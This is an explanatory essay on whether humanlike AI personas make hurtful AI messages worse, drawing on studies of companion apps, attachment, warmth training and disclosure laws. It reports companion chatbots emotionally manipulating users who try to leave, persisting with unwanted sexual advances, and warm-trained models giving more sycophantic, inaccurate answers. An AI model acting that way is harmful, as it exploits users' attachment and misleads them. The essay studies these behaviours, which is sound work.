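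Few other experiments vary both whether a message is manipulative and who appears to have written it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) comes close. It examined how source labels bias people's judgements of fallacious arguments. Participants preferred comments from humans to comments from AI, but they did not always believe the labels. Some suspected that an AI had written the more polished comments labelled as human, while others inferred a human author from typing errors in comments labelled as AI. The study concerns whether people spot a bad argument, which only partly determines whether the argument changes their minds.

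*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) measured people's belief in news headlines. When an AI misclassified the headlines, people believed false ones more and true ones less, and misleading explanations strengthened both effects. The study varied the explanations but not how human the AI seemed.

Most of this evidence is therefore about ordinary persuasion, which may be a poor proxy for manipulation. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages before using them, and they note that labels may have especially little effect on how persuasive fact-based messages are. They expect that labels could matter more if AI persuasion becomes more personal.

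Emotional pressure is the clearest example. Suppose Maya tells Tom that she would be hurt if he asked another tutor for a second opinion. The remark is not evidence about the other tutor, so it can influence Tom only if he cares about hurting Maya. The same remark would be baffling if it came from Ruth's marking program. People who saw a capacity for feeling in an AI tended to be slightly less willing to take its factual advice, but that perception could be what makes emotional pressure work, especially in companion apps, where a user may have known the character for months.

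"You are not bright enough for this course" is a verdict with no argument or appeal for sympathy, so a student deciding whether to believe it has little to go on except how good a judge the source seems to be. If the correlation between perceived intelligence and taking advice is causal, Ruth's program could damage her plans as much as Maya damages Tom's, provided the program seems as good at marking essays as Maya does.

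## What changes when the user has a relationship with the AI?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, and few participants had encountered the AI before. A user of a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, may have talked to the same character every day for years. If Maya had kept Tom company every evening since he left home, her sentence about his essay might affect him very differently.

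### From television hosts to chatbots that reply

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship to describe the lasting, one-sided bond that audiences form with radio and television performers. A host looks into the camera and chats as though to a friend. After a few months, regular viewers feel that they know the host well, though the host has never heard of them.

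De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that users can grow especially close to AI companions because the companions' replies are immediate, personal and apparently caring. The replies also make a new kind of harm possible because a companion can reject a particular user, whereas a television host can disappoint viewers but can't reject one individually.

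Attachment could make a cruel message worse. People seem to feel shame only when the evaluator's opinion matters to them, and Maya's opinion would matter more to Tom after a year of evenings together. She would also be judging him on more than one essay, so her verdict would be harder to dismiss. He might also fear losing her company. *AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophical paper, adds that betrayal by a bot may be especially upsetting because few people expect it. But a long and friendly history would also give Tom a reason to treat the insult as a malfunction.

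Attachment differs from perceived personhood, since people can love an old car without thinking it has a mind. But humanlike cues could increase attachment over time, and that attachment could then make an insult hurt more. A ten-minute experiment would be too short to detect this effect.

### When a companion changes

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 users of Replika, a companion app, to imagine losing their companion and other things, such as their favourite car, app or brand. The users expected losing the car or the app to disappoint them about as much as losing the companion, but they expected to mourn the companion more. Expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for the companion, 47 for the brand and 75 for a pet. Because the same people rated everything, a general tendency to take losses hard can't explain the differences. But the researchers recruited them through Replika's official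 forums, which probably attract the most devoted users.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play for everyone, without warning. Companions that had returned a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts on Replika forums from the weeks before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later update, so the removal very probably caused the reaction. It is harder to tell what upset people. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but those mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The researchers also read 100 posts that software had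 classed as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

They also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Some imagined that, after an update, their companion was cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Their mourning averaged 51 out of 100, compared with 8 among those who imagined an update that changed nothing. When the company offered to restore the old version, mourning after the cold update averaged 39. So users expect rejection by a companion to hurt. But the experiment did not include a less humanlike product that turned equally cold, so it can't show that seeming like a person makes the rejection worse.

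In another experiment, with 302 users, the update made the companion more capable. Mourning averaged 21 when the update only improved the companion's understanding of language, but 40 when the companion could also talk to thousands of other people and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. People don't usually mind that ordinary software serves other customers, so these users seem to have minded because they cared what the companion's affection meant. This is some evidence that perceived personhood matters.

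People also become attached to general-purpose chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, one user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described a companion "being ripped out of my arms". *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 changes or shutdowns on 19 platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately afterwards on the related Reddit forums. Several of these increases were larger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. However, apart from cases where users lost the companion altogether, the study included only changes that had provoked a documented backlash, so its averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update.

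### Manipulative goodbyes

Some companion apps discourage users from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o pose as a user on six apps. In 200 conversations on each app, it exchanged a few messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers looked for six tactics in the replies: complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to suffer from being left, demanding an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and refusing to let the user go. Five of the apps used at least one tactic in an average of 37 per cent of replies, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

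Next, 1,161 adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each received a randomly assigned reply and could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
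|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did, but apparently not because they enjoyed it. In the statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear "one more thing", while anger helped explain why the tactics drew more messages. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, 43 per cent were polite about it, and 15 per cent objected. Participants objected more often when Jessie claimed to need them (21 per cent) or grabbed their arm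 (33 per cent). Some participants later called the chatbot "clingy" on Reddit and compared it to abusive former partners.

The most effective tactic does not depend on perceived personhood, since a vague email subject line can arouse the same curiosity. It provoked no detectable backlash. The plea not to leave makes sense only from something that has needs. It kept people for the shortest time of the five tactics and made them much more inclined to quit the app.

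A plea to stay might work much better on someone who has known Jessie for a year. Guilt did not help explain why anyone stayed, but De Freitas and colleagues had doubted it would after so short an acquaintance, because people usually feel guilty towards those they are close to. They also found that "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but that tactic relies on curiosity, and fifteen minutes is too short for much of a relationship to form.

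### Unwanted sexual messages

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, analysed 800 reviews of Replika in which users complained of unwanted sexual messages. In 22 per cent of them, users said the chatbot kept making advances, often after they had objected. Others received advances despite choosing a "friend" or "brother" setting, or got a blurred sexual image and then a request to pay for a subscription.

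Reviewers disagreed about who was responsible. Many treated the chatbot as the harasser and called it creepy or disgusting. Others blamed the company for using seduction to sell subscriptions, and one thought previous users had corrupted the chatbot. Some believed employees were typing the messages. That belief changes more than whether the sender seems to have a mind. Some of the chatbots claimed to be watching users through their cameras, and a human stranger might really be doing that.

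Users did not need to be attached to Replika to find its advances upsetting. In about 10 per cent of the reviews, users complained that the advances began unusually early, sometimes in the first few messages. But some long-standing users had relied on Replika for emotional support, and said they were hurt because they felt it had turned into something else.

The reviews show how people interpret such messages. They don't show how common each interpretation is, because people who ignored or welcomed the advances had no reason to complain. They also don't show whether perceived personhood makes the messages worse, because there is no comparable set of reviews from people who received the same messages from a plain chatbot.

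### Who becomes attached?

Loneliness could explain both Tom's attachment to Maya and his distress at her insult, in which case the same insult from the marking program might have hurt him just as much.

In all studies of people who already have AI companions, the users may have been vulnerable before the relationship began. De Freitas and colleagues describe typical Replika users as people who have few offline friends, do not fit in or are going through hard times. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that after updates to Replika and ChatGPT, signs of poor mental health were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to, but these users may already have been in poor mental health. Do and colleagues mention an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning made the end of an AI interaction feel like less of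 a loss, particularly for strongly attached users. The experimenters controlled the warning but not who became attached, so the strongly attached users may have differed from the others in other ways.

Individual tragedies are even harder to interpret. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to seem like real people, and that they had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship. Even if the allegations are true, the case can't show how much the humanlike design contributed, because nobody can know what would have happened if he had exchanged the same messages with a plainer chatbot. The company later barred under-18s from open-ended chat. Do and colleagues note that some users found the ban itself highly distressing.

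### Weeks with an assigned chatbot

Random assignment prevents self-selection only for the variable that researchers assign. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use Replika or play games for three weeks, and measured how much the Replika group anthropomorphised the chatbot. This design can show the effect of using a companion, but not the effect of seeing it as a person, because participants formed that view themselves.

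In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied a humanlike cue. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an emotionally engaging voice, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They also assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

After adjustment for time spent using the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who used text. This is the opposite of what we would expect if humanlike cues made people lonelier or more dependent. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but also less dependent, than those who could choose any topic.

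But adjusting for time spent makes these results less reliable. People talked to the engaging voice version for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, partly because of the voice itself. Comparing people who spent equal time with each version therefore loses some of the benefit of random assignment. People who used the chatbot for longer were also lonelier and more dependent, but they had chosen to use it more. And since every group used a chatbot, the study can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

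Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They changed a model's behaviour by adding a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. Adding the vector made the model warmer, funnier and more likely to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with the model at one of five vector strengths, from very cold to very warm, every weekday for four weeks.

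People who used the warmer versions of the AI became more attached. At the end of each week, they rated their sadness that the conversations were over 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who used the colder versions. They also felt better understood (by 10.3 points) and saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool (by 14.5 points). Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version. Four weeks with a warmer version had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

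The warmer versions also made people 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious. Kirk and colleagues found no such effect in a separate study where people had only one session and answered the question a month later. Brief experiments may therefore underestimate how much humanlike behaviour changes what people believe about an AI's mind.

This trial provides good evidence that a more humanlike style causes attachment. It did not test whether attachment makes a cruel message worse, though one result seems to suggest the opposite. At the end, participants could say goodbye to their AI, and 44 per cent did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. But each version wrote its own replies, and the coldest one probably wrote the coldest goodbyes, so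 the result may only show that people dislike cold replies, not that the same reply hurts less from a warm AI.

Assigned relationships may also be much weaker than chosen ones. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 new university students to two weeks of texting a fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, although Sam expressed more empathy than the students did. Afterwards, a third of the participants with human partners exchanged contact details, while very few kept talking to Sam. Students' reactions to an insult from Sam might therefore have been poor evidence of how people feel when a companion of several years insults them.

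### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to spend weeks with either a humanlike or a plain AI and then sent them the same hurtful message. Such a study could give half its participants a tutor like Maya and half a program like Ruth's for a month. Both AIs would remember the same facts about each student and give equally good advice. On the last day, half of each group would receive an identical harsh comment on a piece of their writing, and the other half would receive an identical neutral one. The students would rate how hurt they felt right after reading the comment and again the next day.

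Another group of students could use the plain program for most of the month and meet Maya only on the last day. If her comment hurt them less than it hurt students who had known her for weeks, the relationship would matter as well as the name and voice. This comparison would also need a control group that got the neutral comment under the same conditions.

The basic version has four groups. Five hundred people in each would be enough to detect the half-point amplification in the earlier invented example. The total, 2,000 people, is about as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited.

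The experiment is ethically difficult because the comment has to hurt. A specific warning would put participants on guard, but without one they could not fully consent. The researchers would also be encouraging people to form an attachment to see how much it could hurt them. Explaining afterwards that the comment was scripted would correct a false belief about the writing, but it might not undo the hurt and could add a sense of betrayal.

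Some precautions would help. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, weekly debriefings, and advice on relationships with AI when the study ended. Researchers could also tell everyone at the start to expect some criticism, use a comment no harsher than a strict teacher's, and explain the deception within minutes, though they would then lose the next-day rating. But a milder comment would probably produce a smaller difference, which would take more participants to detect. Researchers would also have to exclude children and anyone severely lonely or depressed, who may be the people a cruel message from a companion would hurt most.

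## What does this imply for giving an AI a character?

Companies have to choose a persona before that experiment is done, because a chatbot always has some manner, even if it is a flat one like that of Ruth's marking program.

The decision to give an AI a character involves more than amplification, which concerns the same words from different sources. A new persona usually changes the words too, so it can affect how often an AI writes something harmful as well as how much each harmful message hurts.

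### How developers make a persona

The simplest way to give a chatbot a character is through its interface. A company can add a name, a picture, a voice or the "typing" icon people see when a friend is writing back. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) suggest in *All Too Human?* that such an icon may encourage people to treat the exchange as a social one. A researcher can add these cues without changing what the AI writes.

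The college could also write instructions that the model reads before the student's first message, such as "You are Maya, a patient and encouraging writing tutor." These system instructions affect the wording of every reply but do not change the model itself, so the same model could be Maya at one college and a nameless marking program at another.

Character training changes the model. A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, so it can imitate a cruel critic or a kind teacher. Developers then train it to favour one way of behaving. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) name three common ways to do this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, though companies disclose little about their exact methods.

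The most direct way to give an AI a character is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to write replies like those in a set of example dialogues. To make models warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote each AI reply to be warmer without changing its content, and trained five models on the results. The models gained most of their extra warmth in the first two passes through the data.

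Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses preferences instead. People pick the better of two replies, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. The second model's scores then serve as rewards for the first. If people tend to pick the friendlier reply, the first model becomes friendlier, even if nobody intended that.

Constitutional AI replaces many of those human choices with written principles. A developer might write "Be honest about weak work without belittling the student", and a model then uses that principle to revise replies or judge which of two follows it better.

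A model can pick up humanlike traits that its developers didn't intend. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of dialogues from common training sources, which found that a fifth of the dialogues mentioned things that would seem humanlike coming from an AI, such as crying at a film. Training a model to be helpful or harmless can introduce others. Developers may therefore have to train traits out of a model even if they only want a plain tutor.

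### One criticism in three versions

Suppose a student submits an essay that states an opinion and then summarises the reading. Here are three ways to tell the student that the essay will fail.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | "The essay takes a position but gives no reason for it. Paragraphs two to four only summarise the reading. It would not pass." |
| Warm | "Thanks for sharing this. You take a clear position, but you haven't given a reason for it yet. Paragraphs two to four mostly summarise the reading. It wouldn't pass as it stands, but you can fix that." |
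| Warm with claimed feelings | "Thanks for sharing this. I've loved reading your work this term, so it makes me sad to write this. You take a clear position, but you haven't given a reason for it yet. Paragraphs two to four mostly summarise the reading. It wouldn't pass as it stands, but you can fix that, and I'd be so proud of you." |

The warm reply is friendlier than the plain one, but it also contains better news. "Only summarise" has become "mostly summarise", the position is now "clear", and the student learns that the essay can be fixed. If students responded better to the warm reply, we could not tell whether it was because of the tone or the news.

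This comparison is cleaner because adding the claimed feelings takes 22 more words and leaves the criticism unchanged. In those words, Maya claims love, sadness, future pride and a shared history, but gives no information about the essay. The added words also give the student a new worry, because another weak essay would presumably disappoint Maya.

Neither comparison is a test of amplification, because the students would not be reading the same words.

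Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, rank systems by what they claim about themselves. Systems at the lowest level claim nothing humanlike. Those at the next level have humanlike features but remind people that they are machines. Systems at the level above that imply thoughts or goals of their own, with phrases such as "I'll think about it". Those at the highest level claim emotions, desires or a lasting self, as Maya does when she writes that she is sad. The warm reply does not fit neatly into any of these levels, because it is friendly without using "I" or mentioning a machine. Warmth can evidently vary independently of claims about a self.

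### Which features can developers adjust?

Akbulut and colleagues list nineteen humanlike features. Thirteen concern what the AI writes, such as stating opinions or calling the user a best friend. The other six concern its name, voice, face, body or movement.

For *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people to rewrite AI-generated text to make it less humanlike. They combined these edits with suggestions from earlier research and identified 28 types of change. The table applies some of the features and changes to a tutor, with illustrative examples and drawbacks.

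| Feature | Humanlike version | Plainer version | Possible cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and voice | "Maya", with a warm voice | An unnamed text box | Students use it less |
| First-person pronouns | "I found two errors" | "There are two errors" | Almost none |
| Claimed feelings | "It makes me sad to write this" | Nothing | Less apparent sympathy |
| Claimed past | "I used to hate essays too" | "Many students hate essays" | Less sense of fellowship |
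| Claimed needs | "I'd miss you if you left" | Nothing | None for the student |
| Empathy | "That sounds like a hard week" | Nothing | An upset student feels ignored |
| Memory of the user | "You did this in March as well" | Each essay treated as the first | Worse feedback |
| Advice | "You should cut this paragraph" | "This paragraph repeats the first" | Less useful feedback |

Making a tutor as machinelike as possible would defeat its purpose. Participants in the editing study removed advice and value judgements because these seemed to imply opinions, but a tutor has to judge essays. The participants also disagreed about what seems human, with some removing expressions of uncertainty and others adding them.

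Participants also removed aggression and sarcasm, partly because these seemed to show "attitude". An insult is therefore itself a humanlike cue. Ruth may have seen nothing personal in the marking program until it told her she was not bright enough. Even if an experimenter gives a program no name, face or voice, having it insult someone makes it seem more like a person. That would shrink the difference between the two sources and could hide some of the amplification.

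A persona also develops over a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) had a language model play the user in 960 conversations with each of four AI models from 2024. Each conversation had five rounds, and other models checked the replies for fourteen humanlike behaviours. For nine of these behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening round. A humanlike reply was also more likely after another humanlike reply, although this may be partly because some topics invite several such replies. A developer who tests only an AI's first reply could miss much of the persona that users will see.

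To check that these behaviours matter to people, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used system instructions to tell the model to show either many of the behaviours or few. People rated its humanlikeness at 4.0 out of 5 with many and 3.25 with few. Instructions alone can therefore change perceived humanlikeness a good deal, but the researchers did not test whether this made criticism hurt more.

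### What warmth does to accuracy

Changing an AI's style can also change the content of its answers. In the final version of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) compared the original and warm versions of five models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions made more errors on all four sets of questions, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average.

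The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London being the capital of France. Students who have just failed an essay may well be both sad and mistaken about why they failed.

Retraining alone does not seem to have caused the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably not notice the problem. Adding system instructions to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less and not as consistently.

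OpenAI disputes that warmth has to have this effect. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) argued that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test separately. Both sides could be right, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to be warmer without also training them to correct people, so they showed what happens by default. A developer who rewards both might avoid the effect, but the spokesperson's statement is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. The models in the experiment also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

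With a warm Maya as the essay tutor, the more likely danger is that she will tell Tom a failing essay is nearly there, rather than insult him. Warmth could replace insults, which students notice, with false praise, which they welcome, as people welcomed flattery in the sycophancy experiments.

### What developers want from their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. The document states that encouraging certain humanlike qualities "may be actively desirable", but that Claude should not flatter people or foster reliance that is not in their interest, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

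Several of Askell and colleagues' rules would apply to Maya if the college had built her on Claude. A business can give Claude another name and personality, but even then Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. It should ignore a business's instructions to demean users in ways they would not want, and it should not exploit users' emotions to manipulate them against their own interests. It also should not tell white lies, so Maya should not praise a bad essay to spare Tom's feelings. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always meet these aims.

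OpenAI announced a new version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It organises the guidance around five values. One is care, which includes attending to people's circumstances and following social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version also drops much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

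*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay on OpenAI's approach, deals more directly with perceived personhood. It separates whether an AI is conscious from how conscious it seems to users. OpenAI prioritizes the second question because it affects people most directly and researchers can study it. The essay calls the design goal "warmth without selfhood", which is close to the table's warm reply with the claimed feelings removed.

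Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic is more open than OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the possibility that its models are conscious, and that it has a team studying the question. This matters for personas because a company unsure whether its model has feelings may consider it dishonest to train the model to deny them.

### Does it help to tell people that it is an AI?

Lawmakers have relied heavily on disclosure. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

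The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this requirement was to take effect in August 2026.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules for humanlike AI, published in December 2025. The draft required reminders and also prohibited verbal abuse and emotional manipulation that damage users' dignity or mental health.

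A label could help Ines. If she learned that a program had written the insult, she would have less reason to think a teaching assistant despises her. But Tom would learn nothing new from a label, because he already knows that Maya is software. If Maya's name and warm voice make the insult worse, a label would not remove them.

People can also know they are talking to an AI without acting on that knowledge. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* notes that even users who are certain AI is not conscious can become deeply attached to it. Babel and colleagues cite an argument that people can misapply social norms to a chatbot even when they know what it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a persuasive chatbot remained just as persuasive when they added a prominent AI notice.

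The wording of a disclosure also matters. Cheng and colleagues are unsure whether disclosure can work by itself, and cite a reply in which an AI claimed to have been a teenager between 2008 and 2012. One participant only changed the teenager to "a young AI", so the reply disclosed that it came from an AI but still gave the AI a childhood.

A notice meant to reduce the hurt would give people a reason to take the remark less personally. The college might write, "This program has read one essay and knows nothing else about you." That could make a judgement of Tom's intelligence hurt less, whether or not he sees Maya as a person. Telling angry customers that a chatbot was "just a bot" helped them, but it was mainly a warning not to expect good service. Researchers would need to test a notice about judgement with actual criticism.

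The Chinese draft's prohibition on verbal abuse concerns the output itself, so it would protect Ruth as well as Tom.

### Making the AI less humanlike

A developer could respond to the evidence with one or more of four policies. Nobody has established that perceived personhood amplifies harm, so the developer might ask whether each policy would still make sense if it does not.

The most cautious policy is to make AI less humanlike everywhere. This does not require anyone to predict when an AI will go wrong, which helps because outputs like Maya's insult to Tom are unplanned. It should also reduce attachment, since people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became less attached to colder versions of an AI. In the accuracy experiment, the cold models were at least as accurate as the warm ones.

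A plain persona makes every conversation slightly less pleasant, but few people ever receive an insult that it could soften. Suppose that it makes each harmless session 0.1 points less pleasant and each insult 0.5 points less hurtful. It then does more good than harm only if there is more than one insult for every five harmless sessions, and no college would keep a tutor that insulted students so often. One could object that a lasting humiliation is worse than any number of slightly duller sessions, and for a companion app with suicidal users, preventing the rare disaster may well matter most. For an essay tutor, though, the calculation is a serious reason not to choose a plain persona.

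Plainness can also do harm. Customers were more put off by failed bookings when the chatbot seemed machinelike. Babel and colleagues want systems to be open about being machines, but they acknowledge research that casts doubt on whether such a robot can be an effective tutor or companion. To justify the policy, a developer would need a randomised trial that measured learning and well-being in ordinary sessions as well as hurt after harsh ones. If perceived personhood turned out not to amplify harm, only the effects on attachment and accuracy could justify the policy.

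A narrower policy would keep Maya warm most of the time and make her machinelike only when she delivers criticism or bad news. The experiments with angry customers and poor offers give this some support, and students would keep the benefits of a friendly tutor.

But people read meaning into a sudden change of tone. Users of companion apps expected to mourn if an update made their companion cold, and Tom might take Maya's flat voice as a sign that she had given up on him. After a few weeks, he would also recognize that voice from the first word and know that he had failed.

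The policy also does not help with unplanned insults, because an AI that recognised an insult in time to change its style could simply not send it. The policy could still apply to deliberate criticism and bad news, but a machinelike style may work against the user in those cases, for example by making a poor offer easier to accept.

Training a model to make the switch could have side effects. Askell and colleagues believe that training Claude on even a narrow rule often changes its behaviour more widely. They worry that a rule to always recommend professional help could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule to turn cold when the news is bad might likewise teach a model to withdraw from people in trouble, although this is speculation. The obvious test would compare students whose tutor is always warm, students whose tutor is always plain, and students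 whose warm tutor turns plain to criticise them, after several weeks of use.

### Keeping the warmth without the feelings

Another policy would allow the warm reply in the table but not the one that claims feelings. The student would lose little, because those claims contained no information about the essay. An AI that never claims to need anyone also has fewer ways to pressure people emotionally, as the companion did when it pleaded with its user not to leave. These are good reasons to drop such claims even if the claims don't affect how much insults hurt.

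How much the policy would reduce amplification depends on why the insult hurts, which the experiments have not settled. If it hurts because Tom thinks Maya feels contempt for him, removing the signs of feeling should help. If it hurts because he thinks she meant to humiliate him, as Yam and colleagues' emphasis on agency suggests, the policy may do little, since Maya can seem to have intentions even if she never mentions feelings.

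The policy also wouldn't fix the problem with accuracy. Warm wording could still make Maya too kind about Tom's essay, so a developer would also need to train her to correct people.

An AI can avoid claiming feelings without denying them. Babel and colleagues regard an AI's claim to be a self as "an explicit lie" at present, whereas Anthropic treats the question of consciousness as open. A company that shares Anthropic's uncertainty could train its model not to bring up feelings and to express uncertainty if someone sincerely asks. The subject should seldom come up with an essay tutor.

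The trial by Kirk and colleagues cannot show what the policy would achieve, because the warmer versions of the AI were also more likely to claim feelings. A better trial would give everyone an equally warm AI and randomise only whether it claims to have feelings. After several weeks, the researchers could compare how attached people in each group were to the AI and how they reacted to the same criticism.

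### Limiting harmful output instead

The remaining policy is to accept a humanlike character and set stricter limits on what it may write, so that people receive fewer insults. In the invented figures at the beginning, an insult raised hurt by 2.0 points when it came from the machinelike marking program and by 2.5 when it came from the humanlike Maya. Total hurt would be the same if Maya sent four insults for every five from the program (4 × 2.5 = 5 × 2.0). The amplification might be much larger for someone who has confided in a companion for years, and the limits would then have to be stricter.

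Wrong answers are a harder case because warmth can make them more common. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, warmth training raised error rates by an average of 60 per cent relative to the original models. If each error also did 25 per cent more harm when it came from a humanlike source, the total harm would double (1.6 × 1.25 = 2), and the developer would have to halve the number of errors to bring harm back to its original level.

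However, the college could put the same limits on the marking program, and if amplification is real, the program would then do less harm than Maya. A humanlike character therefore needs some benefit of its own to justify it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions of the AI made people feel better understood, but four weeks of use had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

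Strict limits can also block honest criticism. A filter that removed every hurtful sentence would remove "It would not pass". Askell and colleagues ask an AI to treat people with basic dignity and tell no white lies. That is a reasonable standard for a tutor, but applying it to a particular sentence takes judgement. "You are not bright enough for this course" clearly fails it. "You may find the next course very difficult" could be cruel or kind, depending on the student and whether it is true.

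To show that the policy works, a company would have to count demeaning, manipulative and wrong replies under each persona it was considering. It would need to include long conversations, because many humanlike behaviours do not appear in the first reply. It would also need to include conversations with unhappy users, because the warm models made the most errors there. It should look separately at users who seem attached to the AI, and could check how often they receive a reply that would be cruel coming from a friend. Companies can already attempt to identify these users. In October 2025, Axios reported, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its users were sending messages that suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.
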